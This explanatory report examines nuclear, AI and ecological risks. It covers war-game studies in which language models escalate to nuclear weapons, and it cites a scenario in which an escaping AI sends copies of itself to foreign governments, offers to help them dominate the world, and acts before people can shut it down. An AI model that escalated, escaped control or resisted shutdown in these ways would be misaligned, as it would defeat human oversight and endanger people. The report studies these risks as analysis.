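Governments have agreed more easily to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of that decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. American defence legislation for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. None of these commitments provides for inspections. Analysts currently believe that nuclear forces use AI only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*.

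AI Frontiers' commentary argues that the pledges were easy to make because no leader would want to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In China, that power belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. There is also no record of past nuclear wars from which an AI could learn.

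Rendall and colleagues are less confident. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state might want something similar if it feared that a sudden first strike would kill its leaders or leave them too little time to respond. This is the main way an AI race could undermine the pledges.

A human can also remain formally in charge while depending on AI for nearly all the information behind a decision. According to AI Frontiers, American leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an incoming attack and choose a response, and new gliding missiles that evade sensors could cut this to less than ten. The danger isn't entirely new, because a submarine near the coast could already strike quickly. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most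 dangerous options in the first days and dropped them after longer discussion. A president with eight minutes to respond to a high-confidence computer-generated warning would have no time for that discussion. The existing pledges address who gives the order, but do almost nothing about relying on AI under such time pressure.

### War games with AI models

Researchers have studied how language models behave when put in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, one model controlled eight nations that interacted over 14 turns. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and nuclear weapons were used in a few runs.

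Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had chosen it.

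The results below give the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column came from simulated accidents, so the column makes the models look more willing to start such a war than they were. Counting both sides of each game, models had 42 chances to start one, and only Gemini did so deliberately, once. In 95% of games, both sides at least made nuclear threats or raised the alert, but press reports and AI Frontiers' commentary gave the impression that the models resorted to nuclear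 weapons that often.

Nevertheless, no model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. In one game it behaved cautiously for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before the end. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. There were only a few games of each kind.

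The rules probably encouraged escalation as well. Every game had a winner, the models were told in many scenarios that backing down would be disastrous, and Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. A model that played the risk-tolerant leader aggressively may just have been following its instructions. No humans played the same games, so the results do not show whether people would have been more careful.

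Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how 214 national security experts, playing in teams, and language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but according to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. The models also failed to represent differences between the people they were playing. That makes them a poor substitute for human players, since real cabinets contain both hawks and doves. The study covers one scenario and older models, and seems to be the only close comparison so far.

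*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models would cooperate in 1,535 short scenarios based on known AI risks, each with two players and two options. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. Overall, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together 39% of the time.

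| Model | Best joint choice in prisoner's dilemmas | Best joint choice in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as game theory predicts, usually cooperating in stag hunts and refusing to in prisoner's dilemmas, so a choice counted as a failure here does not always indicate aggression. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, cooperating more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Another AI model wrote and filtered the scenarios, and two people checked a sample of 30. Most usefully, changes to the rules, such as adding a mediator, improved the results by up to 31%.

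These studies cannot give the probability that an AI would start a real nuclear war. The models had nothing at stake and no control over real weapons, and no government is known to have given an AI that control. The studies do show that models from different companies, and even the same model in different situations, can give very different answers to similar questions. This is a problem for a government that uses AI for advice, because an official who adds a deadline to a question might unknowingly change the advice from cautious to aggressive.

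### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues think the third danger, losing control of the AI, could be far worse than the other two. Fearon says he has no considered view on it, so his defence of nuclear deterrence is no reason to worry less about this danger. Missiles on submarines can deter a government that wants to protect its cities, but they might not deter an AI that has no cities to protect.

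A race increases this danger partly because more projects are willing to take a chance. Suppose ten developers each judge separately whether a dangerous system is safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Secrecy makes it worse, since developers who hide their work cannot warn one another about mistakes.

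Rivalry could also help an AI trying to escape control. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Governments that trusted one another might report the offer, but one that was losing a race and feared its rival would be more tempted to accept. People and a powerful AI could also face a security dilemma, in which people want to shut the AI down before it becomes too strong and the AI has a reason to act first.

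Unlike a rival's defeat, a rival's loss of control over a superintelligence benefits no country, so a government that learns how to keep one safe has good reason to share the method even with an enemy. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

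## How close ecological collapse is and whether it could end civilisation

Harari treats ecological collapse as a danger on the scale of war and AI, and says it has already begun. This combines three separate claims: that ecosystems are deteriorating, that some could collapse abruptly, and that collapse could end civilisation or the human species. The evidence for deterioration is overwhelming. The evidence for abrupt collapse is good for a few systems, especially coral reefs. Researchers have neither shown that ecological collapse would end civilisation nor ruled it out.

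### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed a way to measure the state of the whole planet. They chose nine processes that keep the environment stable, such as the climate and the ozone layer, and picked one or two measurable quantities for most of them. For each quantity they estimated how far people could push it before the risk of large and lasting damage began to rise, and they called these limits planetary boundaries. The baseline is the Holocene, the mild and fairly steady period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and built cities. A second threshold, beyond each boundary, marks high risk.

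The latest annual assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026), found that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate change, damage to living nature, fertiliser pollution and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone. Forest clearance, changes to fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their boundaries, and *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) reports that they are the only two to have improved over the past decade.

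The table compares some of the boundaries from the 2025 edition with the values in the 2026 edition. The boundaries come from The Human Quest's *The Nine Planetary Boundaries* (2026), and the values come from Globaia (2026).

| Measure | Boundary | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | at most 350 | 426 |
| Extra heat trapped (watts per square metre) | at most 1.0 | 3.1 |
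| Extinctions per million species-years | at most 10 | about 100 |
| Nitrogen added by people (million tonnes a year) | at most 62 | 165 |
| Share of original forest still standing | at least 75% | 64% |
| Ocean aragonite level, which falls as seawater acidifies | at least 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Ozone layer (Dobson units) | at least about 277 | 286 |

Scientists set the boundaries cautiously, so crossing one does not mean that collapse has started. The count of seven crossed boundaries also gives the same weight to the ocean, which is barely past its limit, as to the extinction rate, which is ten times its limit. The boundary for synthetic substances has no number, but the assessors judge that people have crossed it because industry releases new substances faster than anyone can test them.

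Some critics object to the idea of global boundaries. In a 2012 review for the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold. Fertiliser, for example, ruins particular lakes and bays, so a world total is a poor guide to where the harm is. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm criticised the biodiversity boundary because they thought that ecosystems deteriorate without any global tipping point, and that a "safe" limit could encourage people to ignore damage that falls short of it.

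Defenders of the planetary boundaries framework argue that a boundary marks rising risk, even where there is no tipping point. This is reasonable, but it means that the number of crossed boundaries shows only that pressure on the environment is high and, for most of the nine processes, still growing. It cannot show how close collapse is.

### What extinction rates measure

The extinction rate in the table counts extinctions per million species-years. Watching 10,000 species for 100 years would amount to a million species-years. At the current estimate of 100, about 100 of those species would die out in that time, or about one a year.

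Harari spoke in Cambridge of thousands of species dying out every year. If the world has about eight million species, a common estimate, a rate of 100 extinctions per million species per year means about 800 extinctions a year. For thousands to die out each year, the rate would have to be several times higher or there would have to be many more species. Either is possible, because most species have no scientific name and researchers have to extrapolate from groups they know well, such as birds and mammals. Lists of confirmed extinctions miss insects and snails that nobody was monitoring, while estimates based on lost habitat can be too high.

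A mass extinction usually means the loss of at least three-quarters of all species. At a constant rate of 100 extinctions per million species per year, this would take about 14,000 years. The extinction rate may well rise, but it does not measure what people depend on most directly. A fishery can fail, or a region can lose its pollinating insects, without any species going extinct.

### Coral reefs and their tipping point

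A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. If the water stays too hot for several weeks, the corals expel the algae and turn white, which scientists call bleaching. They can recover if the water cools soon, but otherwise they starve. Seaweed may then cover the bare rock and stop young corals from settling, so the reef can stay dead even after the water cools.

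How often heatwaves hit a reef matters as much as how intense they are. Suppose each severe bleaching kills half the coral and the survivors grow back at 5% a year, so the reef needs about 14 years to recover. If bleaching comes every 20 years, the reef can survive indefinitely, but if it comes every six years, only about 14% of the coral is left after 30 years. A small rise in average temperature can therefore destroy a reef that would otherwise survive, by making bleaching more frequent.

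The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led from the University of Exeter, estimates that warm-water coral reefs reach their tipping point at about 1.2°C of global warming above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range from 1°C to 1.5°C. Warming had reached about 1.4°C by then, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2025). *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) gives a slightly lower estimate of current warming, 1.35°C, and adds that 2024 was above the top of the range. From January 2023 to September 2025, about 84% of the world's reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, though not all of that coral died.

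Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) declared that the planet had officially passed the threshold. The estimates are less definite, since present warming is above the central estimate of the threshold but still within the range, and one hot year does not establish a lasting average. But the doubt concerns only a few tenths of a degree, because the report considers it virtually certain that reefs will tip even if warming stops at 1.5°C. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, was more hopeful, telling *The Guardian* that reefs were declining but that corals showed signs of adapting and some reefs might survive 2°C.

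Up to a billion people benefit from these reefs, according to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*. Hundreds of millions rely on them for food, work or protection from storms, the Mail & Guardian reports, and many would lose their main source of protein or income without them. Losing the reefs would meet the definition of ecological collapse and be a disaster for many tropical coasts. But most of the world's food comes from farmland far from any reef.

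### Whether the thresholds are only years away

Harari has warned that critical thresholds may be only years away. This is correct for 1.5°C of warming. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said in October 2026 that a lasting rise above 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The planet has been warming by roughly a quarter of a degree a decade, which would take it from 1.4°C to 1.5°C in about four years. In the best scenario UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require countries to cut emissions by 45% within ten years, but their current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

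Projected warming by 2100 is 2.8°C under present policies and 2.6°C if governments fulfil every pledge, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Growth in emissions has slowed, however. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but by only 0.8% a year since 2016, and were roughly flat in 2025. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. But flat emissions still warm the planet, and five more years at today's level would raise the eventual peak by about 0.1°C.

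It is much harder to say whether these temperatures would tip other systems. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) cites an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that could tip. Six of them, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, are likely to do so at 1.5°C to 2°C. That assessment, led by David Armstrong McKay in 2022, put Greenland's threshold at 1.5°C, with a range from 0.8°C to 3°C. The world crossed the threshold decades ago if it is 0.8°C, but would not cross it this century under present policies if it is 3°C.

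The full consequences of crossing a threshold can also come much later. Coral can die in months, but an ice sheet takes centuries or thousands of years to melt. A government might have only a few years to prevent the eventual loss of West Antarctica's ice, while its successors might have several centuries to move their cities. Harari's warning is therefore sound if it means that people may soon make some losses irreversible, but it would be badly misleading to conclude that societies will collapse within years.

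The slow timetable is a poor reason to wait. Countries are in a similar position to the groups in an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, which failed to avoid a disaster whose threshold they did not know. Estimates of the warming that would commit Greenland's ice sheet to collapse span more than two degrees, so each country can hope that its own emissions will not be the ones that cross the threshold.

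### From failed harvests to failed states

Environmental damage would most plausibly bring down a society by disrupting its food supply. Drought or heat ruins harvests, prices rise, and people who cannot afford food leave or riot. A government losing tax revenue and public trust may then be unable to keep order, leaving armed groups to fight over the remaining resources.

Governments' own responses can make such a crisis worse. In a simple example, food-exporting countries grow 60 units of grain, eat 40 and sell 20, while importing countries grow 40 and buy those 20. The harvest then falls by 10% everywhere. If the exporters still keep 40 units for themselves, they have only 14 left to sell. The importers grow 36 and buy 14, so they have 50 units instead of 60, a loss of one-sixth, while the exporters eat as much as before.

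Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood used 41 studies to trace the links from climate change through food insecurity to societal collapse, which they measured by how many people a society loses to conflict, death and emigration. Kemp thinks their study may be the best of such a chain. But evidence that each link exists does not show how often a crisis runs through all of them, since most droughts do not cause a famine and most food crises do not bring down a state.

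Climate has had a real but modest effect on armed conflict so far. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned a group of experts. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, and they considered poverty and weak government much more important. Climate change seems to add to conflict mainly where states are already weak or ethnic groups are divided. Nobody knows whether this would still hold at 3°C of warming, because no modern society has lived through it.

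The historical evidence is similar. Droughts and small changes in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of states, including the Khmer and Western Roman empires, but many others survived such shocks. Kemp's best example is Caracol, a Maya city that went through two comparable droughts. It came through one with little sign of trouble, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, at a time when the city was torn by war and inequality. This suggests that the severity of the drought did not decide the city's fate. However, a single city cannot establish a general pattern, and archaeologists are more likely to look for a drought where a city fell than where nothing happened.

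Modern societies have advantages that Caracol lacked, such as world trade, food reserves and weather forecasts. But trade can also spread a shock from one country to another, as in the grain example.

### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They named famine, extreme weather, conflict and infectious disease as the main ways it could kill on a global scale. About 30 million people live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. In one scenario, that number would rise to about two billion by 2070, and the affected areas would include two nuclear powers. The scenario shows what could go wrong rather than what is likely, because it assumes rapid population growth and higher emissions than present policies imply.

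Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie objected in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that studies of the effects of climate change already relied too much on extreme emissions that the world was unlikely to produce. Kemp instead cites an analysis of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which found that fewer than 10% of the mentions of a temperature rise concerned 3°C or more. In a survey of IPCC authors, more than 60% expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. Both complaints could be justified, since researchers may run the most extreme scenario too often and still write too little about what 3°C would do to governments and food supplies.

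Kemp accepts that cheap renewable energy has made the worst emissions scenario increasingly unlikely, but his main reply is that the climate could respond more strongly than expected to lower emissions. For instance, land plants and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide people emit, and the *Planetary Health Check* raises the possibility that models overestimate how long this can continue. This uncertainty is serious, but some of Kemp's figures make it look larger than it is. He gives an 18% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cause 4.5°C of warming or more. The IPCC considers 2.5°C to 4°C likely (a probability of at least 66%). If the rest is split evenly, only about 17% is left for everything above 4°C.

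He also mentions a model in which a type of low cloud breaks up, adding about 8°C of warming, at carbon dioxide concentrations that the world could approach by 2100. In the original study, the clouds broke up at about 1,200 parts per million. The concentration is now 426 parts per million and has lately been rising by about three a year. It would have to rise by more than 10 a year to reach 1,200 by 2100.

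### Whether it could kill everyone

Kemp writes that "we do not know" whether ecological collapse could cause human extinction, and that the same is true of every other suspected cause. The only fairly direct route to a lifeless planet would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate, as they may once have done on Venus. The IPCC concluded in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing this, though Kemp notes that newer cloud models make this conclusion slightly less certain.

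The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who wrote two of the best-known books on humanity's long-term future, think a direct route is very unlikely. Ord concluded that parts of the Earth would remain habitable even after extreme warming, and MacAskill concluded that large-scale farming would still be possible. Kemp objects that both replaced a hard question with an easier one, because people on a habitable planet could still fight over food with nuclear weapons, and a society can collapse even if its land is fertile. He is right about civilisation, but habitable land is strong evidence against extinction by heat alone, since the species would survive if even one self-sufficient population did.

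The science writer Mark Lynas disagrees. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that 4°C of warming could threaten a global collapse and that 5°C to 6°C or more might end in human extinction. Kemp finds this more convincing than the optimists' case because it rests on geological precedent. Warming probably played a central part in the Earth's past mass extinctions, and a 2021 study put the threshold for another at 5.2°C. That is almost twice the warming UNEP projects for 2100, though temperatures could keep rising afterwards. Humans might also survive a mass extinction, since many species do, and people live in nearly every climate and can store food and move crops. These advantages would not save everyone, because feeding eight billion people takes far larger harvests than feeding a few hundred thousand survivors.

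Most writers on extinction treat ecological damage as a risk factor. It harms some regions much more than others and usually happens slowly, which gives people time to adapt or move. But it could leave governments poorer, more frightened and less able to cope with a war or a pandemic.

Kemp's own extinction story fits this description. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and the NATO countries spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. Nobody is left to maintain the spraying, so the warming it had prevented arrives within decades. The survivors then face failing fisheries, new diseases and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They cannot rebuild industry because earlier generations have used up the fuel that was easy to reach.

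Kemp calls the story speculative, and it depends on many separate disasters happening in the right order. Warming makes several of them more likely, but a war and a virus cause many of the deaths. He rejects the question of whether climate change is an existential risk, because he thinks no single hazard is one. He focuses on the overall danger a society faces, which depends on its inequality and its capacity to cooperate as well as on the climate. He suggests that a more equal and cooperative world could have survived the same ecological conditions.

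## How rivalry between states and AI affect the environment

Kemp considers how well a divided world would cope with ecological damage, but division may also increase the damage. Rival governments may fail to agree on climate policy, burn more fuel to win an AI race, or go to war. The evidence is mixed in each case, because industrial rivalry has helped make clean energy cheap, AI can save energy, and a war can shrink the economy that produces emissions.

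### Climate talks in a divided world

On 7 January 2026 Trump directed American departments to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which countries hold their climate talks. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), describes the bodies as contrary to American interests. No other country has announced that it would leave the climate convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

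The immediate effect of the United States leaving the climate convention is smaller than it sounds, because the country had already stopped reporting its emissions, attending the talks and paying its share of the core budget, about 22%. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that an American exit would have been a serious threat ten years earlier but is not one now. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, was more concerned. American diplomats have often brokered compromises between other countries, so the remaining members may find it harder to agree.

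Trump also opposes climate policy at home, so he might well have left even if the United States had no rivals. Concern about relative advantage is clearer in the case of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, largely because American opponents objected that it did not require China and India to cut their emissions. A powerful state can also obstruct cooperation among others. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs, and negotiators with the loss of their visas, if they backed a UN plan to cut emissions from shipping. Governments then postponed the plan.

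The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, COP31, was the longest in history, but countries could not agree on its main political text, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. A small group had blocked any such reference, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blames the EU. It says the EU threatened to walk out and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact. Whoever was at fault, the consensus rule made deadlock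 likely because opponents of either a strong or a weak text could block it.

The disputes at COP31 in Antalya were mainly about fossil fuels and money. Even in a peaceful world, countries that sell oil would want to protect their market, and poor countries would want help adapting to a warmer climate. COP31 is therefore good evidence that cooperation is difficult, but weak evidence that rivalry between great powers is the reason. Negotiators agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, though many results were limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries adopted a goal of getting 35% of the energy people use from electricity by 2035.

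Rivalry can also take money away from climate policy. In February 2025 the British government said it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for higher defence spending. Britain's climate funding for poor countries comes out of its aid budget, so it competes directly with defence for money.

Researchers have tried to measure the overall effect of tension between states on emissions, usually with an index that counts newspaper articles about war and other international dangers. In *Does geopolitical risk escalate CO2 emissions?* (2021), Muhammad Khalid Anser, Qasim Raza Syed and Nicholas Apergis found that emissions in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa rose with the index. A year later, Syed and other colleagues studied a similar group of countries and found this pattern only at low levels of emissions, while at middle and high levels, more tension went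 with lower emissions. Oil prices, which also affect emissions, tend to rise in the same years as tension, so these studies do not establish whether tension raises or lowers emissions.

### How rivalry made clean energy cheap

China has supported its solar, battery and electric-car industries for years, partly to depend less on imported oil and partly to lead the industries that might replace it. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and little more than $100 by 2025. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) finds that half of the emissions the world now avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided in China. Emissions growth also slowed over the past decade while relations between the great powers worsened.

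Cheap solar panels are the best evidence that rivalry does not always harm the environment. But Chinese factories made panels cheap partly by selling them worldwide, which rivalry now makes harder. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (John Helveston, Gang He and Michael Davidson, 2022) compared actual prices with what they would have been if each country had gradually switched to domestic manufacturers. Open trade saved installers in the United States, Germany and China about $67 billion from 2008 to 2020. If countries made the switch after 2020, panels would cost 20% to 25% more in 2030 than under open trade. That would slow the spread of solar power but undo little of the earlier fall in price. For example, a panel that fell from $100 to $10 would cost $12.50 after a 25% rise.

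Cheap technology has not been enough to stop warming. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. That figure is a little below UNEP's projections.

### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world total, according to the IEA. The agency now projects, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3%. Consumption by all data centres grew by 17% in 2025, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

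The emissions from generating this electricity are still small. The table compares three IEA figures with the 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people are expected to emit in 2026 from fossil fuels, cement and land use.

| Data-centre emissions | Million tonnes of CO2 a year | Share of 2026 world emissions | Days of world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent level | about 180 | 0.4% | 1.5 |
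| 2035, latest central projection | about 350 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 2035, faster growth | up to 500 | 1.2% | 4 |

The first figure comes from the IEA's *AI and climate change* and the last from an IEA presentation (2025). All three cover every kind of data centre, so AI's share is smaller. But they leave out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, and the first also omits backup generators.

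Projections of AI's energy use are unusually uncertain because AI is becoming more efficient while people are using it for more demanding tasks. The energy needed for a given task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year, but video generation and agentic work can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If each task needs a tenth of the energy it did before, but users move to tasks that are a thousand times as demanding, consumption per task rises a hundredfold.

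Data centres have a much larger effect on electricity demand in some places. The United States accounts for nearly half of the electricity they use worldwide, and they use about 21% of Ireland's electricity, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. Coal provides about 30% of the energy for data centres worldwide, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), though the IEA expects the shares from gas and renewables to grow.

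American developers who cannot wait for a grid connection are also building their own gas plants. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of these may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If 27 gigawatts ran 60% of the time and emitted 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, as an efficient gas plant does, they would add about 57 million tonnes a year, or just over 0.1% of world emissions. Because gas plants can run for decades, those built in a hurry today could still be adding to emissions long after the race is over.

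### The AI race as a reason to burn fossil fuels

The AI race could do more harm through the policies it helps to justify than through the electricity it uses. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States would lose its "AI arms race" with China unless it took full advantage of fossil fuels (Nover, *Doug Burgum's coal-filled energy plan for AI*). At a gas industry conference that September, he said "the real existential threat right now is not a degree of climate change" but losing the AI arms race for lack of power (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025, *Burgum*). He called rising temperatures "all solvable". Warming has now reached 1.4°C, and the IEA expects at least about another degree this century.

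The administration has made similar arguments in its policies:

- In April 2025 Trump told officials to identify regions where coal power could supply AI data centres.
- The AI Action Plan that July promised to reject "radical climate dogma", and an order issued the same day told agencies to exempt more data-centre projects from full environmental review.
- In May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant, open days before it was due to close. The order cited a regional shortage of power. In July, publishing a study of the grid's reliability, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the AI race would require much more round-the-clock electricity.

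The AI race is probably not the Trump administration's main motive for promoting fossil fuels. The administration already favoured them, and the race gave it another argument. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of new American generating capacity in 2024, and buyers of gas turbines face a wait of years. A government that wanted as much power as possible, as soon as possible, would welcome all of these sources, but the administration halted work on nearly finished offshore wind farms. Jesse Jenkins, who models energy systems at Princeton, told Schonhardt and Hiar that this was the biggest single threat to America's ability to shape the future of AI.

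China's policy also suggests that rivalry does not determine which fuels a country uses. New data centres in its national computing hubs must get 80% of their electricity from clean sources. China still burns a lot of coal, but its government sees cheap clean power as an advantage in AI, while the American government treats climate policy as a handicap.

### How much AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions in three sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. It puts the emissions from all data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, which is higher than the IEA's estimate, partly because it assumes that electricity will get no cleaner.

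| Sector | What AI would change | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better forecasting and grid management get up to 20% more from solar and wind | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy, ambitious case | Substitutes reach 18–33% of consumption instead of 8–14% | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, highly ambitious case | Substitutes reach 27–50% | 1.7–3.0 |
| Cars | More shared journeys, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

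More than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes at the top of the range comes from the highly ambitious case for food. That case requires AI to help design substitutes that taste as good as meat and cost no more, and people to buy them. This is a bold assumption, since American sales of plant-based meat fell in the early 2020s. Without any savings from food, about 2.3 billion tonnes remain. That is still more than the highest estimate for data centres, but most of it depends on the single assumption about solar and wind.

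Stern and colleagues also left out rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to consume more, and any use of AI by high-emission industries. An oil company, for example, can use AI to find and extract more oil. The underlying data are not public, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

The IEA is more cautious. It calculates that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if companies adopted them widely, but it sees "no momentum" towards that and says the actual effect could be marginal. Driverless cars, for example, might draw passengers away from buses and trains. In its latest report, the agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. It also estimates that faster economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, so the two effects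 might roughly cancel out.

These possible savings are a good reason to use AI, but a country does not need to win an AI race to get them. Software that forecasts wind power or plans delivery routes does not need superintelligence, and a government could promote it while slowing development of the most advanced systems.

### Nuclear winter

War could damage the environment far more quickly than failed talks or data centres. A nuclear explosion over a city can start thousands of fires, which may merge into a firestorm. The rising air carries black soot with it. If the soot gets above the clouds, rain cannot wash it out, and sunlight heats it so that it rises further into the stratosphere. There it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The ground cools, less rain falls, and frosts shorten the growing season, so harvests fail in countries that took no part in the war.

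Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how several amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people would be without food by the end of the second year. The first three rows below describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia.

| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
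|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

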